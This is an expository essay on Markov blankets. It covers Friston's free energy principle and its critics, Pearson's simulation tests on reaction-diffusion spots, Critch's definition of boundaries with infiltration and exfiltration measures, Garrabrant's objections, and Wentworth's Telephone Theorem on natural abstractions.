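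This makes the flux result less damaging to Friston than its size suggests. Flux is computed from both sides of the boundary, so it is a poor choice of blanket, and someone defending Friston could fairly reject it. Pearson kept it as his main variable because switching to whichever variable screened best would have meant choosing the blanket after seeing the results. The result for edge concentration is harder to dismiss, since people who call a cell's surface its blanket have that kind of variable in mind.

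He also checked whether crowding, the age and size of the spots, or fluctuations across the whole grid explained the dependence, and they did not. A second method of identifying spots, which did not use the dividing lines, gave nearly the same nonlinear result, with the flux raising the dependence from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The linear result was less stable. When the second method also separated touching spots, the remaining correlation dropped to about −0.07.

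Pearson eventually found that the flux, together with the concentrations in a band of the surrounding field, screens off the spot's interior from the region beyond the band. He conditioned on both and measured how much information the interior still shared with that region. For comparison, he repeated the measurement with disks of the same size placed where there was no spot.

| Dependence in nats, by width of band | No band, flux only | 8 grid points | 16 grid points | 24 grid points |
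|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are noise in the estimate. A band about one spot radius thick screens the spot off almost completely from everything beyond it, so Friston was right that short-range coupling produces blankets of a kind. But empty patches of the field have blankets too, and theirs are thinner. The screening therefore comes from diffusion, and having such a blanket does not distinguish a spot from the space between spots.

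Pearson lists several limits. The two averages are coarse summaries of the interior and exterior. Averaging cannot create dependence that the full concentrations lack, provided that the regions the algorithm draws do not depend on the values. However, some other choice of blanket might still screen off the interior from the exterior. The dynamics have no random fluctuations, whereas Friston's theory assumes them, and the results cover one setting of one model. Pearson could not prove that the simulation had settled into the steady state that the theory requires, although the separate runs agreed closely.

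Perhaps the most important limit is that he tested a single instant, although a blanket may more naturally concern histories. The chemicals can cross a spot's edge only by diffusing through it, so the full history of a thin boundary might well separate the two sides even though its present state does not. The test does not settle whether it does, or how to treat organisms that move or replace the material of their boundary.

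### From a blanket to a belief

Friston also claims that if a system has a blanket, its internal states will look as if they were inferring the outside. Pearson applied this idea to the spots as well. He treated the exterior as the hidden quantity, the flux as the observation, and the interior as encoding a belief about the exterior, then calculated Friston's free energy for each spot. The results look meaningful. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rises as a spot approaches division, drops when the spot splits, and rises again in the daughters.

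However, a much cruder measure, which involves no probabilities or beliefs, has a correlation of 0.93 with the free energy over a spot's life cycle. Pearson took the average profile of activator from the centre of a spot outwards and measured how far each spot departs from it. Both this measure and the free energy depend partly on the size of the spot. The divergence, the part of free energy that measures how wrong a belief is, was typically about 0.01 nats, so the free energy was nearly equal to the surprise of the flux. The two equations that determine the chemistry include none of these quantities. Pearson concludes that a well-behaved free energy is not evidence of inference, because a flexible enough model will fit almost any smooth system.

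Biehl and colleagues had already found that the general argument fails, even for systems that satisfy both of Friston's blanket conditions. In 2013, Friston reasoned in roughly three steps:

1. The internal and active states descend the surprise of the system's own states, and they can equally be described as descending free energy.
2. Free energy is surprise plus divergence, so the divergence must have no slope in the directions of the internal and active states.
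3. The divergence is therefore at its minimum, which is zero, and the beliefs match the actual probabilities.

Biehl and colleagues showed that the required beliefs need not exist, which undermines the first step. They also showed that the third step doesn't follow from the second. A divergence with no slope anywhere in those directions is constant along them, so it isn't at a minimum, and the constant need not be zero.

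For example, suppose that the temperature outside a cell is normally distributed around the sensory reading $s$, with a standard deviation of one degree, and that the active and internal states add no further information. Suppose also that every internal state corresponds to the same belief, a normal distribution around 500 degrees with the same standard deviation. The divergence is then $(500-s)^2/2$ nats. Neither the internal nor the active state appears in this expression, so the slope is zero in both directions and the cell descends free energy as Friston's lemma requires. At a reading of 20 degrees, the divergence is 115,200 nats. The cell meets the condition even though its belief is far too hot at this reading and never changes.

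The later version of the theory attaches beliefs to the most likely internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to it, but they call it a different proposal and raise a new difficulty. The most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so two cells with identical surfaces but quite different chemistry inside would have the same beliefs. If the blanket is exact, the actual interior also never predicts the outside better than the surface does. Biehl and colleagues consider it unclear whether the interior or the surface encodes the beliefs.

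Biehl and colleagues say that their results do not affect the work of the many researchers who build a model of an agent that minimises free energy and compare it with behaviour or brain activity. The failure is in the attempt to derive such agents from physics and a blanket.

### Tools and boundaries

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that even a correct theorem about blankets would not show where an organism ends and its environment begins. Their argument starts from the ordinary use of Pearl blankets. A neuroscientist who wants to study a mental process can measure only its effects, such as changes in the magnetic field around the head. She draws a network linking the hidden process to the measurements, and the blanket of a variable is the set of other variables she needs to estimate it. Bruineberg and colleagues call this "inference with a model". The blanket is part of her model, and she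 has no reason to think it corresponds to a membrane in the head.

They then argue that the location of a blanket depends on which network someone uses to model the system. The accepted way to choose between networks is to prefer the simplest one that accounts for the data. If the data come from a scanner that cannot resolve single neurons, the best network will not contain single neurons or blankets around them. Friston made a similar choice in his simulated soup when he decided which particles influenced which. He counted only their electrochemical interactions and left out the forces with which they pushed and pulled on one another. Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this, and counting the forces might have produced a different blanket.

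A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues show how easily writers move from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets. In a 2018 paper, Allen and Friston write that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which a user of Pearl blankets could accept. One page later they write that the boundary is "known technically as a Markov blanket", and that the system's existence depends on conserving it. Bruineberg and colleagues call this reification, the mistake of treating something abstract as concrete. They call the project behind it "inference within a model", in which the theorist draws a single network containing both an environment and an agent inferring that environment, and places the blanket between them.

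Moving from the first kind of blanket to the second requires assumptions that are not in the definition of a Markov blanket. The variables must match real divisions in nature, the states inside must make up an agent, and the sensory states must be what that agent observes. In the knee-jerk example, the doctor's hammer and the patient's motor command both act on the spinal neurons. If a blanket were enough for inference, the spinal neurons would be inferring the doctor's intentions from the hammer. Bruineberg and colleagues think this stretches the idea far beyond its purpose.

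Friston's followers can keep to Pearl blankets, which are sound but do not show where minds or organisms end. Or they can add the assumptions, but then their philosophical conclusions depend on those assumptions, which the mathematics does not support. One group of supporters claimed that blankets are "a result of the system's dynamics" and that organisms therefore set their own boundaries, but later in the same paper wrote of "placing our Markov blanket" around the human species. Bruineberg and colleagues object that a boundary a theorist can place anywhere is just a tool.

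This is a good argument against inferring boundaries from the mathematics alone, but it does not show that Friston blankets do not exist. Scientists often conclude that something in a successful model is real, and they always need a further premise to do so.

### Replies to the critique

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the critique together with 35 commentaries. In one of them, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning against using a tool to make claims about reality. But they reject the sharp division between treating blankets as pure instruments and treating them as features of the world, and propose a continuum instead. This fits ordinary scientific practice fairly well. For example, a cold front on a weather map is partly a drawing convention and partly a real change in the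 air.

Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, disagree more strongly. They deny that it is a mistake to treat blankets as real when describing the boundaries of organisms, and they appeal to a form of structural realism, the view that a successful theory can be right about how things in the world are related, whatever those things are in themselves. On this view, if the independences in the model match those in the organism, the blanket describes something real about it. That seems right, but someone still has to show that the independences match. In the one system where Pearson measured them, they did not match at the edge of the spots, and a thick band where they did match could also be drawn around empty space.

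*The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) welcomes the distinction but argues that Bruineberg and colleagues did not take their criticism far enough. It argues that even if we accept Friston blankets as a theoretical idea, there is reason to think they cannot serve the purpose Friston's supporters intend.

Bruineberg and colleagues object to "Markov blankets all the way down", with one around every cell, organ and person. A defender can answer that no theory of agents should be expected to yield a single boundary. Clark holds that the boundaries blankets indicate can change over time and that a creature can have several at once. A kidney and the person it belongs to may both be real units, and which one matters depends on whether the question is about filtering blood or choosing a holiday.

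This reply answers the complaint that there are too many boundaries, but not the complaint that any boundary will do. Half a cell also has a blanket, as Bruineberg and colleagues point out, and few people would count half a cell as a unit of any kind. Friston proposed identifying the blankets of living things by looking for those that change least. Pearson's spots roughly meet that standard, judging by how slowly they move, but their edges still fail to screen off the inside from the outside.

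In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues sort the disagreements into three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what someone who uses them must believe about the world, and what they can explain. They end by criticising indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

### The Markov blanket trick

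Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection in *The Markov blanket trick*. As Pearson summarises it, they argue that a theorist can impose a blanket on a system after the fact and then redescribe whatever the system does as inference. If this works for any system, no observation could count against the claim that a system infers its surroundings. For example, Bruineberg's group reports an earlier demonstration that a steam engine with a Watt governor (a pair of spinning weights that regulates its speed) performs active inference, but it is hard to say what we learn about the engine from this.

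The argument rests on two premises, that any system can be given a blanket and that having a blanket is enough to justify talk of inference. Someone can accept the logic but deny the first premise, as Friston does when he says that a candle flame has no blanket. Pearson's results give this reply some support. He notes that if "Markov blanket" just means the edge of any lasting thing that exchanges material with its surroundings, the spots trivially have one, and the objection holds. If it means that inside and outside are independent given the boundary, the claim that something has a blanket can be tested, and the spots' edges failed the test.

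But the reply saves the theory from being empty by making it false in some cases where its supporters would expect it to hold. It also works only for thin boundaries. Where influence spreads by diffusion, a thick enough band will screen almost any region from what lies beyond it, so the first premise is close to true for such systems. That leaves the second premise in dispute. Friston and colleagues require a consistent map from the expected state of the interior to that of the exterior, as well as a blanket. Pearson did not test whether the spots have such a map, and he declines to conclude from their blankets that they perform even approximate inference.

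## Critch's definition of a boundary as a directed Markov blanket

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wanted to define boundaries because he thought utility theory, the standard mathematics of preference and choice, lacked a definition. His argument in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) starts from bargaining theory, which needs a disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if the talks fail. Bargaining theories usually treat this point as a constant, but negotiators can often change it, for instance by threatening each other's homes. Critch argues that the disagreement point stays fixed only if something protects it, such as a front door or a national border, so bargaining theory depends on boundaries that its axioms leave out. He also expected a definition to help with eight problems in AI alignment: confining an AI system, getting it to accept correction, stopping it from optimising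 more than a task needs, limiting its side effects, defining what would have happened if it had chosen differently, handling trained models that are themselves optimisers, dealing with human preferences that change over time, and reconciling reasoning about consequences with confinement and correction.

The definition itself came three months later, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022). A living system, in Critch's sense, is:

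1. a part of the world,
2. with a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the viscera, from everything else, so that neither directly causes changes in the other,
3. where the boundary has active features that carry influence outward and passive features that carry it inward,
4. and where the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four of these properties in place.

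Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" for short. He does not limit it to organisms, and his examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard, and a national border.

### The world in four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states $W_0, W_1, W_2,\dots$ in which a transition function gives the probabilities for the next state based only on the present one. Each $W_t$ includes every detail of the world at that moment, so Critch's blankets don't depend on which variables a modeller includes, unlike those in the sprinkler network. But nobody can write down such a state, so anyone who applies the definition to a real cell will be working with a model again. Critch also knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and he doubts that either would make the concept useless.

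He then splits each state into four variables, which correspond closely to Friston's four sets.

| Critch's variable | Friston's counterpart | What it may directly influence at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, $E$ | external states | $E$, $P$ |
| Passive boundary, $P$ | sensory states | $E$, $P$, $A$, $V$ |
| Active boundary, $A$ | active states | $E$, $P$, $A$, $V$ |
| Viscera, $V$ | internal states | $A$, $V$ |

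The split must lose no information and count none twice. The four variables together determine $W$, and $W$ determines each of them. The variables need not occupy separate regions of space. The passive boundary consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls, and the active boundary consists of those that the viscera mainly control. One can think of the passive features as perceptions and the active ones as actions.

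Four influences are missing from the table: $E$ on $V$, $E$ on $A$, $V$ on $E$ and $V$ on $P$. Friston's equations of motion leave out the same four. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020), which works within Friston's framework, adds that a system keeps its blanket if it loses an influence, for instance if its sensory states stop acting on its active states, but not if it gains one that the blanket forbids. Real organisms often gain forbidden influences. For example, an X-ray can damage an organ without leaving any trace in the skin. Critch therefore requires only that the four influences be weak, and he measures how weak they are.

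### Infiltration and exfiltration

Infiltration is the information that gets into the system without passing through the passive boundary, and exfiltration is the information that gets out without passing through the active boundary. Both are conditional mutual information, added up over time in some way:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Infil}&=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\;I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\\ \text{Exfil}&=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\;I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t\mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)\end{aligned}$$

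Infiltration is how much the present state of the environment helps you predict the next state of the viscera and active boundary when you already know the present state of the viscera and the whole boundary. Exfiltration is how much the present state of the viscera helps you predict the next state of the environment and passive boundary when you already know the present state of the environment and the whole boundary.

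The formula takes $V_t$ as known, so information the system already has does not count as infiltration. For example, someone who watched the rain this morning still has information about the weather, but it came in through their eyes. It also does not matter that the idle pump in the cell membrane once moved acid to the outside, since this gives neither side any direct influence over the other now.

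Agg combines the values from each step, and could be an average, an average that discounts later steps, or a maximum. Critch leaves the choice open, though it can change the result a great deal. If a boundary lets nothing through for 999 steps and one bit through on the thousandth, its average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step and its maximum is 1 bit. An average seems right for a person who once had an operation, because a single breach matters little over a lifetime. A maximum seems right for a laboratory that stores smallpox, where a single breach could be disastrous.

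For example, let $E$ be the result of a new fair coin toss at each step, and let $P$ record each result one step late. At any moment, $E$ and $P$ are then independent fair bits. At each step, the viscera copy $P$ with 90% probability and $E$ with 10% probability. The active boundary only copies the viscera and does not affect anything outside.

Suppose $P$ is 1. The next $V$ is 1 with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so someone who knows only $P$ has about 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the next $V$. Someone who also knows $E$ has no uncertainty when $E$ and $P$ match and 0.469 bits when they differ, which is half the time, so the average is 0.234 bits. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.052 bits a step. Exfiltration is zero. Other rates of leaking give the following values.

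| Chance that $V$ copies $E$ directly | Infiltration (bits a step) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.052 |
| 50% | 0.311 |
| 100% | 1 |

The example also shows how Critch's measure differs from Friston's steady-state blanket. At any single moment, the current toss has not yet affected anything, so $E$ and $V$ are exactly independent given the boundary. The boundary is therefore a perfect steady-state blanket, although the viscera have a leak. Conversely, in the four-number system of Biehl and colleagues, inside and outside are dependent given the blanket, but neither directly influences the other, so both of Critch's measures are zero if the time steps are short enough. His definition is therefore much closer to the version of Friston's blanket that concerns whole histories.

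Zero infiltration and exfiltration do not guarantee independent histories, because independence also requires the random fluctuations on the two sides to be independent of each other. Suppose that at every step a single new coin toss sets both $V$ and $E$. They are always equal, but neither helps to predict the other's next state, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

Both measures also depend on the length of a time step. If the leak is removed from the example, $V$ always copies $P$, and the result of a toss takes two steps to travel from $E$ to $P$ to $V$. Someone who records only every second step misses the value of $P$ in between, sees viscera that match the earlier toss, and calculates an infiltration of one bit. Critch suggests adding a parameter for the resolution of time in future work and does not think it crucial at this stage, but in this example it determines whether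 a perfect boundary scores as perfect or as no boundary at all.

### Decisions that keep the boundary in place

The fourth part of the definition treats the system as making decisions. A decision rule $r$ takes the present viscera, active boundary and passive boundary, and returns probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. Critch allows any rule with these inputs and outputs, such as one that updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks an action that is good enough, or a neural network with particular weights. Because the environment is not an input, a decision rule can be exactly right only when infiltration is zero. Critch pairs the decision rule with a situation rule, which predicts the next passive boundary and environment without using the viscera, and so can be exactly right only when exfiltration is zero.

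The description error of a rule measures how badly it predicts what the system does. One of Critch's suggestions is to take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's, averaged over the states they depend on. With this choice, the error at each step splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{error of } r \;=\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\;+\;\text{average divergence of } r \text{ from the best possible rule}$$

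The best possible rule gives the true probabilities for someone who cannot see the environment. In the coin example, that rule gives a probability of 0.95 that $V$ will copy $P$, and its error equals the infiltration, 0.052 bits. A rule that gives 0.9 has an error of 0.076 bits. No rule can have an error below the infiltration, so Critch concludes that if a rule has no error at any step, there is no infiltration.

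Critch adds that a small error does not mean the decisions are good. For example, a moth that flies into the same lamp every night could have a very accurate decision rule.

A rule fits a stretch of time well if its combined error over the whole stretch is small. This requires that infiltration stay low throughout and that the system's own actions not stop the rule from being true. Suppose a cell follows a rule under which it stops repairing its membrane. The rule might predict the cell accurately for an hour, but then the membrane gives way, the surrounding fluid starts to drive the chemistry directly, and the prediction fails. A rule that keeps fitting therefore has to include the upkeep that keeps it accurate. Critch describes this as something like a fixed point, since the decision process perpetuates the properties that make it a decision process. The environment also has to be hospitable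 enough, which it is if a situation rule keeps fitting too. Critch thinks this could serve as a definition of a niche.

However, these conditions don't exclude much. In a simulated world on a grid where each point's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, roughly like the one with Pearson's spots, any square meets them if its outermost layer of points is $P$, the next layer in is $A$, and the rest is $V$. Influence travels one point per step, so infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero. The grid's own update law is a decision rule for the square with no error, and it fits for as long as the simulation runs. An empty square therefore meets the conditions as well as one with something alive in it, just as empty disks had blankets in Pearson's test. Critch could rule this out by restricting which rules count as decisions, but he leaves the set of rules open.

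A living thing may even fit the definition less well than the empty square because it moves. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, later based an objection on this difficulty with moving agents.

### Bullets that nobody fires

Infiltration is calculated from a probability distribution over histories, so it depends on how often things happen as well as on what the boundary can withstand. Let $E$ be 1 if someone fires a bullet at a person and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bullet kills the person within one time step, with no earlier sign of it in the state of the skin. For the same skin and bullet, infiltration at that step is 1 bit if a shot has a probability of one half, and about 0.011 bits if the probability is one in a thousand. If nobody ever fires, infiltration is zero and the skin scores as a perfect boundary. It is also zero if somebody is certain to fire, because knowing $E$ then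 adds no information.

A participant on LessWrong, the forum where Critch published the sequence, ran into this problem after proposing a way to find boundaries automatically. The participant planned to train one neural network to split the state of a simulated world into Critch's four variables with as little infiltration and exfiltration as possible, and then another to learn the decision rule. The test worlds would be cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed law. Some would contain only random debris, and others would contain gliders, patterns that travel across the grid and survive disturbances.

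But a world that contains nothing except one glider is so simple that many arbitrary splits would score well. Adding hazards such as bullets removes those accidental boundaries, but someone has to choose the hazards. If everything decays into noise in too many of the histories, even the glider won't score well. The participant concluded that the plan was not viable as it stood.

The proposed repair is to use interventions, in Pearl's sense of setting a variable from outside instead of waiting for it to take a value. An experimenter sets the environment to different values, keeps the viscera and boundary the same, and checks whether the next viscera and active boundary change. If the experimenter decides by a fair coin toss whether to fire a gun, the skin has an infiltration of 1 bit however rarely anyone shoots in ordinary life, while a wall that stops the bullet has none. Interventions can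 also distinguish a system that adapts from one that happens to fit. A stone that exactly plugs a pipe looks as if it has the goal of blocking it, but it doesn't adjust when someone changes the width of the pipe.

Critch's framework already contains what this repair needs, because his transition function covers every possible state of the world, including those that never occur. He also requires the description error to be zero only if the rule agrees with the transition function everywhere. This requirement fails if the error is averaged only over states that occur, because a rule that ignores bullets will then have no error in a world where nobody fires one.

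Someone still has to choose the interventions, since no skin would survive all of them. The proposal is to use only interventions that could come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a shortage of food. This seems better to me than choosing histories directly, because people can investigate which mechanisms a world contains.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, makes a similar complaint about Friston's blankets, arguing that their loose definition hides the difference between inference from observation and inference from intervention. To predict the effects of its actions, a creature needs a causal representation of its own boundary as well as of the world. The commentary concludes that the blanket is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". This conflicts with Critch's aim of defining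 boundaries that different observers can verify.

### Garrabrant's objections

Critch regards his formalism as close to Cartesian frames, alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant's earlier framework for splitting the world into an agent and an environment. Garrabrant called Critch's post his favourite on LessWrong in the past year. He agreed that a boundary is whatever screens off the viscera from the environment, and that it does so only partially. He also credited Critch with adding direction. Conditional independence is symmetric, so *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* draws the blanket as an undirected graph with no line between inside and outside. Garrabrant had also been thinking of boundaries as symmetric, and he learned from the post how much that mistake mattered.

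He disagreed with how Critch divided the boundary into an active and a passive part. He would define the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment, so the two could overlap. Critch replied that his own wording already allows for a mixture, since the active boundary is only "primarily" controlled by the viscera. To sort mixed features, Critch suggested the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors.

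Suppose blood temperature alone explains 30% of the variation in someone's skin temperature, air temperature alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 90%. The Shapley value averages what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Blood gets (30 + 70)/2 = 50 points and air gets (20 + 60)/2 = 40, so skin temperature belongs to the active boundary. With this method, the active and passive parts never overlap, and together they cover the whole boundary.

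Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an earlier draft, but he still found the strict division unrealistic. Some features will seem to be under the control of both sides or neither, and forcing each into one part was "a little too approximate" for his taste. Under the formulas for infiltration and exfiltration, if skin temperature counts as active, the air's direct effect on it is infiltration, and if it counts as passive, the blood's direct effect on it is exfiltration. A feature under joint control therefore produces leakage under either classification, and the only remedy is to break it down into finer features that are each controlled by one side.

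Garrabrant's other objections concern the variables. He thinks it wrong to treat viscera and environments as physical nodes in a graph, for reasons he gives in *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022). One way to pick out an agent is to list the objects that belong to it, such as its atoms. Another is to divide up the possible states of the world, so that one factor describes the agent and another describes its environment. Any list of objects gives a division of states, but many divisions match no list. Listing objects works for an organism, but less well for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, or even for an organism whose environment is predicting it. Garrabrant expects things of this kind to grow more powerful than physical organisms, so he wants a theory that can describe them.

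Critch and Garrabrant hardly disagree on this point. Critch's four variables are factors of the state of the world, and he had said that they need not be regions of space. He replied that he wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries too, which particles describe badly. He suggested calling divisions of objects "parts" and divisions of states "factors", and Garrabrant agreed completely. Garrabrant still suspects that there may be several useful ways to factor the world, with no single underlying factorisation that refines them all. Critch's definition starts from one factorisation and gives no way to compare it with others.

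Critch runs into the same issue when he discusses functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a function, and so chooses for every copy of that function at once. Such an agent draws its boundary around everything that computes the same function. Critch points out that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to decide what counts as an algorithm's inputs, outputs and internals.

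Garrabrant also dislikes models in which an agent persists along a line of time, and he thinks boundaries are an especially bad place to use one. He sees both time and boundaries as mostly a matter of some things screening off others, so he expects that a better account of time would change the account of boundaries in a similar way. One odd result is that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary, because that history helps to screen the agent off from its environment. But Garrabrant admits that his objection is not workable as advice, because he has no replacement and his theory of factored sets cannot yet express which way information flows. If simple notions of time help someone to say something interesting about boundaries, he thinks that is better than saying nothing.

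### What Critch says about Friston

Critch describes his picture of the physical world as very similar to Friston's, in which living things are also subsystems of a larger dynamical system. But he finds Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, so he built the mathematics from scratch using Pearl's approach to causality, which he found easier to apply to decisions.

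After finishing his second draft, Critch came across a diagram nearly identical to his own in the textbook *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022). The book calls the separation between interior and exterior a Markov blanket and, like the first part of Critch's sequence, describes communities as having boundaries. He found the similarities encouraging. His account suggests that he arrived at the division into active and passive parts independently of Friston, though he had evidently read some of Friston's work by then. A reader of his post pointed out that Friston's 2013 paper already divides a blanket in much the same way.

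Critch calls the claim that a living system minimises free energy a crucial mistake, and gives three reasons. One is that many organisms are better described as satisficers, which stop when they have done well enough, than as optimisers. This is probably a fair criticism of models that treat an animal as an optimiser. It is weaker against Friston's physics, where the system only tends towards less surprising conditions and never has to reach a minimum.

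Another of his reasons is that organisms can bargain collectively to save energy, which they can then use for their own goals, and that a theory of energy minimisation does not account for this. As worded, the objection seems to confuse this energy with Friston's free energy, which is a bound on surprise, measured in bits or nats, and has no fixed relation to the energy that an animal gets from food. A herd that saves food by cooperating might raise its free energy or lower it. Critch may mean, more generally, that a theory with a single quantity to minimise leaves no room for goals that vary arbitrarily from one creature to the next, which would be a better objection.

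His remaining reason concerns why living things exist. He thinks the explanation is more likely to be that they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers than that they minimise the surprise to their models of the world. The two ideas are closer than they sound, because in Friston's theory a cell that has stopped regulating itself is in a very surprising condition. They differ when a creature changes its way of life. Someone who emigrates, learns a language and takes up a new trade is in conditions that were once very improbable for them, but a single decision rule might describe them before and after. Friston would have to say that the distribution that defines surprise covers a longer period, or that it has changed.

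### How much of Friston's blanket Critch keeps

Critch keeps three of the five commitments in Friston's use of the term. His blanket belongs to a dynamical system, though he uses discrete steps and doesn't need a steady state. He also doesn't require the blanket to change more slowly than what it separates, a condition that Friston imposed in 2013 and Pearson tested on the spots.

Critch also separates sensory from active parts, with the same missing influences, but he makes the split a matter of degree. For Pearson, the split is one of the conditions meant to make independence possible without guaranteeing it, and independence is the main condition. The two formulas in Critch's definition measure the direction of influence, and the definition allows any amount of correlation between inside and outside at a given moment.

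Critch drops Friston's claim that the inside infers the outside. A decision rule may include Bayesian updating, but a thermostat's rule also qualifies. The viscera need not correspond to probabilities for the environment, so the definition has no counterpart to the synchronisation map. Critch also replaces the minimisation of free energy with a decision rule that keeps itself true. He adds decision-making to the definition as a separate condition instead of trying to derive inference or agency from the blanket, so he avoids the problems that Biehl and colleagues found in Friston's derivation.

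Critch is at least as firmly committed as Friston to the view that the blanket is the thing's real boundary. He uses Pearl's mathematics, but the result is what Bruineberg and colleagues call a Friston blanket. He wants the boundary to have an objective meaning, or at least one that different observers can check, because he hopes AI systems will respect it. In the first part of the sequence, he says that a boundary is more than an arbitrary constraint or social norm and that it should mark a real division in nature.

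The objection about bullets weakens this claim, because two observers who expect different histories will calculate different values for the same skin. Critch's shorter definition from March 2023, which Chipmonk (2023) quotes on a LessWrong page about boundaries, is even looser. It describes a boundary as the "approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space, and leaves out the active and passive parts and the decisions. Critch's examples there include a digital firewall and two social groups that have stopped associating with each other.

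## Wentworth's nested Markov blankets and natural abstractions

Critch uses a Markov blanket to define where an agent ends, while John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, uses a series of them to explain why different minds might end up with the same concepts. People get by with a fairly small stock of high-level concepts, such as trees, water bottles and temperature, and ignore nearly everything about the particles underneath. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds, including AI systems, would arrive at roughly the same summaries of the world.

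Wentworth gave one argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. A million-bit image can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different values, and a learner that considered every way of sorting those images equally plausible would need about that many examples. So the baby must already favour a few ways of sorting them, and its parents must favour roughly the same ones, or language would not work. If AI systems favour them too, people could hope to find concepts they recognise inside a neural network. The hypothesis also matters for describing what people want, since they care about trees and windows, not quantum fields.

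### What matters far away

In the 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth proposed that a good summary of something keeps the information that is relevant far away and discards the rest. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only their total mass and centre of mass matter. Most minds are far from most things, so they should need much the same summaries. Markov blankets appear in the post only as one possible way to decide which variables count as nearby.

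They became central the following year in Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. He models the physics of the universe as a causal graph, with an arrow for every direct influence. A Markov blanket is a cut through this graph, a set of arrows whose removal would split it in two. Given the values that the cut arrows carry, the variables on one side are independent of those on the other. One of his examples is a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can interact with the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the box at the moments of closing and opening, so this blanket has boundaries in time as well as in space.

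Wentworth then draws a series of Markov blankets, each enclosing the one before. If $M_0$ is the state of the innermost blanket, $M_1$ the state of the next, and so on, then any influence from $M_0$ on something "far away", meaning many blankets out, has to pass through every blanket in between. The blankets therefore form a Markov chain, and each one corresponds to a whispered message in the game of Telephone.

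### Cutting arrows and choosing nodes

Pearl's blanket is a set of nodes and Wentworth's is a set of arrows, but both make the variables on either side conditionally independent. Each arrow carries a parent's value to its child, so conditioning on what crosses a cut means conditioning on the parents whose arrows cross it. Every path between the two sides includes one of these arrows. The parent at the start of that arrow cannot be a collider on the path, because the arrow leaves it, so conditioning on the parent blocks the path under d-separation. The remaining variables on the two sides are therefore independent given the values of these parents.

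The arrows also explain why Pearl's rule includes a child's other parents. To find the blanket of rain in the sprinkler network, we can draw a line around rain and its child, wetness. Three arrows cross the line, from season to rain, from sprinkler to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness. They carry the values of the season, the sprinkler and the wetness, which are the three variables in Pearl's blanket.

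A cut does not have to line up with a membrane. For example, in the unrolled loop of environment, boundary and interior, the interior's blanket included part of the environment.

A reader asked Wentworth whether every line through the graph is then a blanket, which would seem to make the idea trivial. He replied that every line basically is one, and that the substantive claim is to have a complete list of the channels between the two sides. For example, if someone forgets a phone number and later finds it in a notebook, the number was still in the notebook, which was part of every layer in between.

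### The Telephone Theorem

Let $f_n(M_n)$ stand for the probabilities of the possible values of $M_0$, given the state of the $n$th blanket. It contains everything that $M_n$ reveals about $M_0$. Under the theorem, $f_n(M_n)$ settles down as $n$ grows, so that in the limit

$$f_n(M_n)=f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

Wentworth calls this equation a deterministic constraint. It describes a quantity that someone could calculate from either of two neighbouring layers and get the same answer. The proof has three steps:

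1. $M_{n+1}$ can carry information about $M_0$ only if it comes through $M_n$, so the mutual information $I(M_0;M_n)$ never rises from one layer to the next. It cannot fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit.
2. The information lost at each step is $I(M_0;M_n)-I(M_0;M_{n+1})=I(M_0;M_n\mid M_{n+1})$. Since the total approaches a limit, this loss shrinks towards zero.
3. Someone who knows $M_{n+1}$ then learns almost nothing more about $M_0$ from $M_n$. The probabilities of $M_0$ given both layers are therefore close to those given $M_{n+1}$ alone. Because the layers form a chain, they are also exactly those given $M_n$ alone, so the two sets of probabilities nearly match.

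Wentworth only sketched the argument. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) gave a formal proof in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of his work.

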